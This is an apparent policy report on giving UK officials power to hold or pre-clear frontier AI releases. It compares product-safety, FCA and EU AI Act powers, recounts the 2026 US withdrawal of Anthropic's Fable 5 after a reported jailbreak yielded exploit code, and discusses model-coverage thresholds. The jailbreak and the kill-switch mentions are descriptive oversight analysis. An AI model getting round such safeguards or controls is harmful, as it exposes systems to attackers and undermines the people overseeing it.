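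Giving the decision to a court would be the most demanding option. In the US, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, while under Anthropic's own draft bill the government would first have to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would protect developers from a hasty order, but would have to understand disputed test results within days. Unless the law paused the launch automatically, it could go ahead while the judge was still deciding.

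AISI is the obvious body to supply the evidence for a hold, but perhaps should not be the one to order it. Its staff learn a great deal from informal conversations with developers' engineers, who would be more guarded with an enforcement agency. Parliament could leave testing with AISI and give the decision to a minister or another regulator. It has already divided the roles this way for takeovers that raise security concerns, where a unit of civil servants investigates and a minister decides. The separation would help only somewhat, because engineers would still know that AISI's findings could lead to a hold.

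### What the order forbids and when it ends

A suspension notice prohibits a company from supplying a product, or offering to supply it, without the authority's consent. The authority can attach conditions to that consent. In Heron's case, officials could bar the general launch but let fifty outside researchers keep testing. If the order forbade only the "release of Heron", the developer might build the same model into an existing app under another name. A better order would identify the model by its weights and cover every way customers could reach it, as well as later versions made by further training.

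A suspension notice may last "for the period needed to organise appropriate safety evaluations, checks and controls". That is a reasonable limit for a charger, which a laboratory can test in a few days, but a notice for an AI model could last very long because researchers can always think of another evaluation. An older version of the notice, in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, could last at most six months.

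The FCA's time limit is stricter and has a clearer purpose. The FCA must normally consult the public before it makes a rule. It may skip the consultation to ban a product quickly, but the ban expires within 12 months, and the FCA cannot impose substantially the same temporary ban again for another year. If it wants the ban to continue, it has to consult and make a permanent rule.

The FCA did this with speculative mini-bonds, high-risk investments that some firms had advertised to ordinary savers. London Capital & Finance, which had sold mini-bonds to more than 11,000 people, collapsed in January 2019. That November the FCA announced a temporary ban on mass marketing, which took effect in January 2020. It consulted during the year and made the ban permanent from January 2021. The expiry date worked as intended by forcing the FCA to justify the policy in public. But the FCA announced the ban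 almost a year after the collapse, and a lack of legal power does not explain the delay, because it had held the power for years.

A statute might let officials hold a release for thirty days, renewable once if they gave new reasons. Twelve months would be too long for most AI models, because competitors would have overtaken a held model by the time it launched. Officials could be given longer than thirty days when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, since publication can't be reversed.

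FCA bans also differ from the other powers because they cover a type of product, whoever sells it. An AI regulator with the same power could, for example, place a three-month hold on all open-weight releases of models above a certain level of hacking ability. This would help if several companies were about to reach the same dangerous capability, and none of them could complain that officials had singled it out. But it would also stop models that nobody had tested, as pre-clearance does.

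### How a developer could fight it

The product safety regulations let a company make its case before officers issue a notice, or afterwards in urgent cases. The company then has 21 days to ask a court to set the notice aside. Officers can issue a suspension notice when they suspect a breach of the safety rules. The court may set it aside only if it is satisfied that there was no breach, so the company has to establish that it complied.

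If Parliament copied this for AI, the developer of Heron would have to convince a court that the model met the safety standard. With current testing methods, the developer might be unable to do so even if Heron were harmless. A hold based on reasonable suspicion could then survive every challenge until it expired, so the time limit would be the developer's main protection.

Firms that dispute an FCA ban have to seek judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the FCA stayed within its powers, followed a fair procedure and reached a rational decision. The judge does not decide whether the product is harmful. Courts would probably give an AI regulator similar latitude on technical questions. They would be less forgiving if officials refused to tell the developer what they had found, though some of the evidence, such as a working method for attacking a water company, would be too dangerous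 to disclose in open court.

The 1987 act also required authorities to compensate a business for a suspension if it had broken no safety rule and had not brought the notice on itself. Compensation is fair to the company and makes officials think before acting. With a frontier model, though, a month's lost revenue could exceed the regulator's annual budget, and officials worried about the cost might let a model launch despite their doubts. Parliament could cap the payments or have the Treasury pay them.

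### The EU's power over AI models

Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act already give the Commission something close to a hold power. Its AI Office usually starts by demanding documents. If they don't show whether a developer is complying with the act, the office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

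Under Article 93, the Commission can then request measures from the developer. It can ask the developer to comply with the act's ordinary duties, or to take steps to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are called requests, a developer that refuses one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

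Oddly, the article sets a specific evidential test for requiring safeguards but not for taking the model off the market. Withdrawal only has to meet the general condition that any measure be necessary and appropriate. EU law always requires the Commission to act proportionately, though, so a court might overturn a withdrawal based on weak evidence. The developer also has a right to respond before the Commission decides, and normally gets at least ten working days to do so, though the Commission can shorten this in an emergency.

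The two articles are better suited to models already on sale than to planned launches. Neither pauses a release while the AI Office evaluates a model. If the developer of Heron gave access on 20 April and the tests took six weeks, European customers could use Heron throughout May. The Commission might try to restrict the model sooner, but it would have to justify doing so without a completed evaluation. It may prefer to negotiate. The act lets it hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

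### The October clause and the peers' proposal

Parliament has debated powers over AI mainly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services from digital attacks and failures. The King's Speech in May 2026 carried the bill over into the new session, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). The bill brings data centres above a certain size under cyber security regulation. It applies to organisations that provide relevant services in Britain, even if they are established elsewhere, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

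Some peers wanted the bill to include an emergency stop. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones had proposed an amendment to let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, and data centres if national security was at risk. He called it a "vital safety net" for halting a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure".

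A shutdown power would apply to systems already running, so it would do little to stop a launch. It would be most useful against an AI agent operating from computers in Britain. If the model ran in Virginia, shutting down a data centre in Slough would not stop it, although the government could try to block access from Britain. A shutdown also would not affect copies of published weights on machines abroad. The proposal is better seen as an addition to a hold power than as a substitute.

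Ministers took a different course. On 12 October Narayan said they were considering how the bill could deal with loss of control over AI, and how organisations could identify and report near misses. A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI-related cyber incidents occur and preventing them from happening again, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

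Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives a more alarming account. Under the new clause, she writes, ministers could inspect AI companies and test their systems largely as they saw fit. They could also make developers run their own tests, and sanction those that refused. If an energy company used a model, or built a product on an open-weight one, the bill could cover the developer as a "critical supplier", wherever it was based. Smith opposes the clause and naturally describes its widest possible use, while the government describes only the use it has in mind. Both accounts could be accurate, since ministers often take broad powers and leave the limits to later regulations.

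The clause does not let anyone hold a release on either account. It starts from an essential service's use of AI, and an unreleased model normally has no such users. The powers Smith lists would help officials examine a model, which is valuable, but a developer could comply with every inspection and still launch on its chosen date. Ministers might later use regulations to require testing before a model is supplied to hospitals or power stations. That would protect those services but would not delay the model's release to everyone else.

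When Smith wrote on 24 October, the clause was still a proposed amendment, and she expected the following Monday to offer the only real chance to scrutinise it. In its report of 18 November, the Commons committee still listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among Britain's gaps. Even once the bill receives royal assent, the government will have to consult and make regulations before developers know exactly what they must do.

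Enforcement against foreign companies would also be difficult. Parliament can pass a law that covers them, but the regulator's ability to collect a fine would depend largely on whether the company has British assets or wants British customers.

### Why a power can matter when officials seldom use it

At present ministers can only ask developers to be careful. "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," Narayan told them in October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). If ministers could hold a release, developers who ignored this advice would risk losing revenue. Suppose Heron would earn £1 million a day in Britain and a hold would last sixty days. A one-in-twenty chance of a hold would cost the developer an expected £3 million. The developer could sensibly spend up to that amount on earlier testing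 and better safeguards if doing so removed the risk of a hold.

Merger control already works partly through the prospect of an order. Companies notify the CMA of many deals they could lawfully complete without telling it, because they would rather know its view before they combine their staff and computer systems. Some then change the deal to meet the CMA's concerns. An AI developer facing a possible hold might likewise delay a feature, restrict access to it or bring in outside testers. No order would be recorded in such cases, so counting the holds would badly understate the effect of the power.

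The power's effect depends on developers believing that officials would find out about a dangerous model and be willing to act. If developers had no duty to notify the regulator, and the regulator had no staff able to assess a model at short notice, developers could safely ignore it. They might also decide they could ignore it if officials let several alarming models pass because ministers feared a dispute with the US government.

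Developers may also give in too easily. A company that wants good relations with the regulator might postpone a launch after a phone call, even if officials could not have justified a formal order. A court would then have no written reasons to examine, and the public would not know that officials had intervened. A statute could limit this by requiring officials to record every request to delay a release and publish it within a few weeks, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

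## What happened when the US government held back models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government held back models from two American companies. On 12 June it issued a legal order barring foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had been out for three days. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. Congress had passed no law on the release of AI models, so the administration improvised with the powers it had.

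### The order of 2 June

Ten days before the first intervention, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Most of it concerns the cyber defence of government networks. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber security agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework for new models. Under the framework, a developer could ask officials whether its model was a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early.

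The director of the NSA decides which models the framework covers, using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. A developer therefore can't tell from public documents whether its model is covered, though officials may share their assessment with it. The 30 days end when other trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

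The order also states that nothing in section 3 shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A White House official later cited this as a bar on compulsory pre-clearance, but the wording only stops officials from treating section 3 as a source of such a power. Section 5 expressly preserves any powers they hold under other laws, and adds that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The order therefore did not prevent the Commerce Department from turning to export law ten days later.

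### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. The US government and Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

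At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in America and Anthropic's foreign staff. The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

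Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Lutnick did not say what had happened since Tuesday to create that risk. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards.

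The evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and Anthropic's. According to Sacks, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and they turned to export controls only when it refused.

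Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known. It later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, and the government published nothing to contradict it. The test is good evidence that Amazon had not uncovered a new ability. It is weaker evidence about whether someone could have extended the technique to Fable's more dangerous abilities, which is what a cautious official would worry about. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a jailbreak that worked across many tasks, but it argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so withdrawing models over one such gap would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

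Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's model-testing unit. The department has not published that evaluation. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

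### What Anthropic agreed to, and what customers lost

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began to return the next day.

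Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, lend staff to the testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for joint research. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with the government. Anthropic's published commitments did not include a promise to wait for approval before a launch. Officials gained more chances to examine the next model but no new right to stop it, though they may not have felt they needed one after June.

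Customers lost Fable for nearly three weeks. One of them, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable, which was "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). When Fable came back, it was slightly less useful because the new filter blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

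British customers had no say in this. The order was aimed directly at them, because the export rules define foreign nationals as people who are neither US citizens nor lawful residents, and companies incorporated outside the US. AISI had helped test the safeguards, but the US government alone decided to withdraw the model.

### Whether the law allowed it

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Officials had often used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* therefore says the instrument is not new, but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Kessler confirmed that the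 State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter.

The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, and the weights never leave the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the export bureau had classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules and said that potential access to technology is not a release.

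The department's best reply probably rests on distillation, in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce the technology, access might amount to a release. The Harvard essay doubts this, because the export rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable version with a foreigner in America as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in specified countries, yet it barred all foreigners.

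Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more generous, calling the legal framework plausible on its face. He suggested that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. But he also pointed out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't already cover it.

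Anthropic was best placed to test these arguments in court, but it chose to comply and negotiate. That made commercial sense, because it got its models back sooner than most lawsuits reach a hearing. The controls ended a week after Legion sued.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cyber security and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it only to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a launch in advance.

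OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the launch, but had not expected them to approve each customer. In practice, OpenAI sent customers' names to the government and received feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The general launch followed on 9 July.

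| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Instrument | Order backed by penalties | Request |
| Reason given | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | Security concerns |
| Access in the meantime | None until 26 June, then Mythos 5 for listed organisations | About 20 approved companies at first |
| General access | 1 July, for Fable 5 | 9 July |

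The hold on GPT-5.6 did less damage than the withdrawal of Fable, because nobody had yet built a product on the new model. It may also have delayed the release by less than thirteen days, since OpenAI planned to continue testing with outside experts during the preview and might have wanted some of that time anyway. But the government had less specific evidence against GPT-5.6 than against Fable, for which officials could point to a reported bypass. OpenAI said that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 had found bugs in two web browsers but had not produced a complete working attack, and so fell below the company's own threshold for critical danger.

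OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer systems, but the company still complied. Customers harmed by the Anthropic directive could ask a judge to cancel it, but those waiting for GPT-5.6 had no order to challenge because OpenAI had formally made the choice itself.

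### Is this licensing in practice?

Critics with very different politics concluded that the United States now licenses AI models without admitting it. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school called it a "backdoor" one. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still used the phrase "de facto" licensing in October. These critics argue that once the government had shown it could remove a leading model within hours, no company could safely treat its next request as optional. OpenAI received such a request within two weeks.

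The White House rejected this. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Kessler's testimony a few days later makes that claim hard to accept. Asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A prudent company will not regard the process as voluntary when the official in charge of restricting models links that power to companies coming forward.

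A developer that hears nothing from Washington can still launch, so the administration has a hold power, and "licensing" is a slightly inaccurate term for it. The administration's discretion is unusually wide because the power has no published test or time limit. Only OpenAI's preview came close to pre-clearance, because companies needed officials' approval to use the model.

The administration's case is better than its critics tend to allow. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026) gives the aims as strengthening cyber security and keeping America ahead in AI, and a light system of requests fits both. Officials dealt with new hacking abilities in weeks, whereas a bill would have taken many months. Fable and GPT-5.6 both reached the public within three weeks of being held back, and companies with less worrying models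 did not have to file anything. Keeping the benchmark secret is defensible because developers could train a model to do well on a published test without making it any safer. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw Fable, a purely voluntary system would have failed the first time a company declined to cooperate.

That last point supports having a legal power to hold a model, but hardly supports borrowing that power from export law. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted a statute to set out how, with a process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

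### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. On 4 August it briefed the leading companies, and it reportedly did not plan to publish the document. Attendees said the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but did not clearly define "state of the art", according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It exempted open-weight models, the only kind that cannot be withdrawn after release, though officials told the companies they were considering whether to include them, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

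Secrecy may defeat the framework's purpose. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that some in the industry feared companies outside the briefings would not volunteer their models for a process they knew so little about. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that foreign governments were also guessing about the framework, and that it was unclear whether Britain could count as a trusted partner. The administration had also told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while the administration carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

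Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The group accepts that the government should test frontier models rigorously, but argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive is deciding which companies may release products, and to which customers, without oversight from Congress or the public.

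On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the government withheld under exemptions for classified material, information protected by other statutes, and internal deliberations. Parts of it may well deserve protection, but the reason for withholding how long a review lasts, who makes the decision, or what a company can do if it disagrees is less clear. If Protect Democracy wins, Americans will be able to read the framework, but the government will not have to change it.

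### Lessons for a British hold power

The American government got Fable off the market within hours, much faster than any fine or court case could have. That speed depended on Anthropic running the model on its own computers and obeying the order. Officials had access to Fable before launch but acted on a report that reached them afterwards, so even a pre-clearance regime might have needed a separate power to act after release.

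The order was far too broad for its stated purpose, because banning a group of users whom the company cannot identify means banning everybody. The eventual remedy was a filter aimed at one technique. A regulator with the power to require specific fixes could have ordered that filter first, perhaps with Fable's security-related functions switched off while Anthropic built it. Officials should have to ask the developer what it can technically restrict, and how quickly, before they issue any order.

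Giving reasons for the order would have helped both sides. Anthropic spent the first days trying to work out what it was supposed to fix, and there was no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. The company has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A regulator could adapt this scale, though it should be wary of one drawn up by the companies it oversees. War on the Rocks argues that even a sound technical case needs a standard process for testing the claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. In June the government had no such process, no second department had to agree to the order, and the order had no expiry date.

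Nobody can tell whether the interventions prevented any harm, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with Fable in those weeks. The absence of a disaster since its return doesn't settle whether it was safe in June. It is also unclear how far the order reflected concern about the model rather than hostility to the company, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Both developers were American, with their staff and headquarters within the government's reach, an advantage that British ministers would lack.

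## Which models would each design cover?

The American order of June 2026 named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic did not need a legal definition to know which models the order covered. A hold power can always work this way, because officials choose the model and notify the developer. Under pre-clearance, developers have to work out for themselves whether a model needs permission.

### How exact the line has to be

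Pre-clearance needs a test that a developer can apply before launch, and preferably before training, while it can still plan for the wait. If a statute required clearance for "highly capable" models, a developer might honestly consider its model ordinary, launch it and be fined because officials disagreed. A more cautious developer would submit models that officials did not want to see.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information. It also requires a state department to advise each year on whether the law's definitions need changing. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. SB 53 doesn't require approval before a launch. A law that did would need to meet these criteria even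 more closely, because a developer that wrongly concluded it wasn't covered would be launching illegally.

SB 53 also defines a release as making a model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under this definition, Anthropic's supply of Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations would count as a release if they used it for their own work.

A hold power can rest on a looser test, such as reasonable suspicion that a general-purpose model would give serious help to an attacker. The vagueness matters less because a developer breaks the law only by ignoring an order addressed to it. But officials need warning of launches, so a hold regime also needs a threshold for which developers must notify them. Parliament could set this threshold low, because sending a notice is much less of a burden than waiting months for permission. Officials could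 still hold a model below the threshold if they heard about it in time.

### Computing power used in training

Legislators have mostly decided which models to cover by counting the arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set it at 10^26. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that align the RAISE Act with Californian law from January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

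The great advantage of this test is that developers can estimate the total before training starts, because they plan large runs months ahead and pay for the chips. The EU also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 operations to help identify general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson said companies should be able to tell fairly easily whether they had crossed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

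A compute threshold covers the largest models whoever makes them, including open-weight models and those from companies with no record of safety problems. It also applies before anyone knows what a model can do, which is useful if the model's worst abilities come as a surprise. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Two models trained with the same amount may differ greatly because one developer had better data or methods, and a small model trained for biology could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements.

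The test also leaves out whatever happens after training. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that developers can make a model more capable by giving it tools or letting it work longer on each answer. None of the threshold laws Ansari examined attaches any duty to the computing power used this way.

Training also becomes more efficient over time, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the most widely discussed threat to regulation based on computing power. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of hacking ability halved every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2026 would need about 6 × 10^24 in 2030, below even the EU's line. A fixed line would therefore miss some small models that would have alarmed officials a few years earlier. It would also cover more and more models, many of them unremarkable by then, because the largest developers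 keep using more computing power.

### How many models that would be

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed each compute threshold. They examined how developers divided computing power between large and small models from 2017 to 2023, assumed that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and ran a thousand simulations. When they tested the method on 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within its 90% range.

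| Training operations | Models by end of 2025 | By end of 2026 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Over 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Over 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

These are running totals, with the 90% range in brackets. A pre-clearance regulator would care more about the number of new models each year. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives about 23 new models above 10^26 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. With the EU's threshold, the figures would be about 40 and 48.

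Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, published a second forecast a month later. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. That is close to Kumar and Manning's 24 for the same date. Epoch's median for the start of 2030 was over 200.

Actual counts are harder to find because many developers don't disclose the computing power they used. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that the group could not confidently rule out. That fits Kumar and Manning's forecast reasonably well. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, tens more models looked likely to cross the EU's threshold within months.

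A British regulator's caseload could be smaller than these forecasts, since some developers would never offer their models in Britain. It could also be much larger. Kumar and Manning think their medians are probably too low, because their data include only notable models. Neither forecast counts later versions of a model separately, and Epoch treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because the company made R1 by further training V3. A clearance rule that required a new application for each important version might therefore produce several times as many applications as there are models. Under a hold power, developers would send the same number of notices, but officials could take no action on most of them.

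### Measured ability

A law could instead cover models according to what they can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a new model as frontier if it does better than every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months.

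Such a test would cover a small model that performs like a large one, and it could take account of tools as well as training. It is also much closer to what the public is worried about than a threshold based on training compute, because harm comes from what a model does.

A developer can't know a model's test result until it has trained and tested the model, perhaps weeks before launch. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. If a high score meant months of waiting, a company would have a reason to test less thoroughly, and the regulator might have to run the tests itself to find out whether the model needed clearance. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that regulators more often rely on computing power, revenue or spending.

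If a design defines frontier models by comparison with other models, it can stop covering dangerous abilities as rivals improve. Suppose a model called Heron is among the best in May 2027 and can break into hospital networks. By the end of 2028 its rivals are far ahead, so Heron no longer counts as frontier, but it can still break into any hospital that has not improved its defences. A new model with the same abilities could then launch without clearance.

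A fixed test, such as completing a simulated attack without human help, avoids this problem, but most new models may soon pass it. A secret test, like the American hacking benchmark, would be tolerable for a hold power, because officials would tell the developer that they were worried. But a company can't comply with a clearance rule if the government won't disclose which models it covers.

### The size of the developer

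Under SB 53, how much a developer must do depends on its revenue. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic report when it releases the model. Only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York now uses the same revenue figure, which replaced a test based on computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

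Anyone can check a company's revenue from its accounts, and a revenue test spares small firms work they could not afford. It is also a reasonable way to decide who pays for the regulator. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of RAISE, charges the state's costs to large developers.

Revenue is a bad guide to danger. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and nothing yet on sale would fall below the revenue threshold, and so might a company that gives its open-weight models away. Under an earlier New York State Senate bill, the test was whether a developer had spent more than $100 million on computing power, which would have covered the start-up. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

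A size test goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold because better training methods do not affect it directly. But since it uses the previous year's revenue, a company could release a very powerful model in its first successful year and not count as a large developer until the following January. If Parliament counted only British revenue, the test would also miss a foreign company whose first British sale was the launch. Worldwide revenue would work better, and the statute could apply to any model available to British users. RAISE does something similar by covering models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York.

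New York also bans large developers from deploying a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file. This is far from pre-clearance, because the statement gives owners, addresses and contacts, and no official has to decide whether the model is safe. But it does show why a simple size test is attractive when the penalty depends on whether a company counts as large.

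### Copies, updates and new tools

Definitions work best for models trained from scratch, but many releases are altered or smaller versions of existing models. Suppose Heron's training used 2 × 10^26 operations, twice California's threshold.

Another company distils Heron by training a small model called Egret on Heron's answers. This might take only 5 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the original RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing power used to distil it cost more than $5 million. The amended act has no such clause. The original clause would still have missed cheaper copies, and a rival that had distilled Heron without permission would be unlikely to declare it. Testing Egret's hacking ability would be a more reliable way to catch it, but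 only if someone thought to run the test.

Suppose Heron's developer publishes the weights, and a small British firm fine-tunes the model, training it a little further for its own purposes. In the EU, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model may take on the developer's duties if the change is significant. The Commission generally presumes that a change is significant when it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For Heron, that threshold would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, according to Freshfields.

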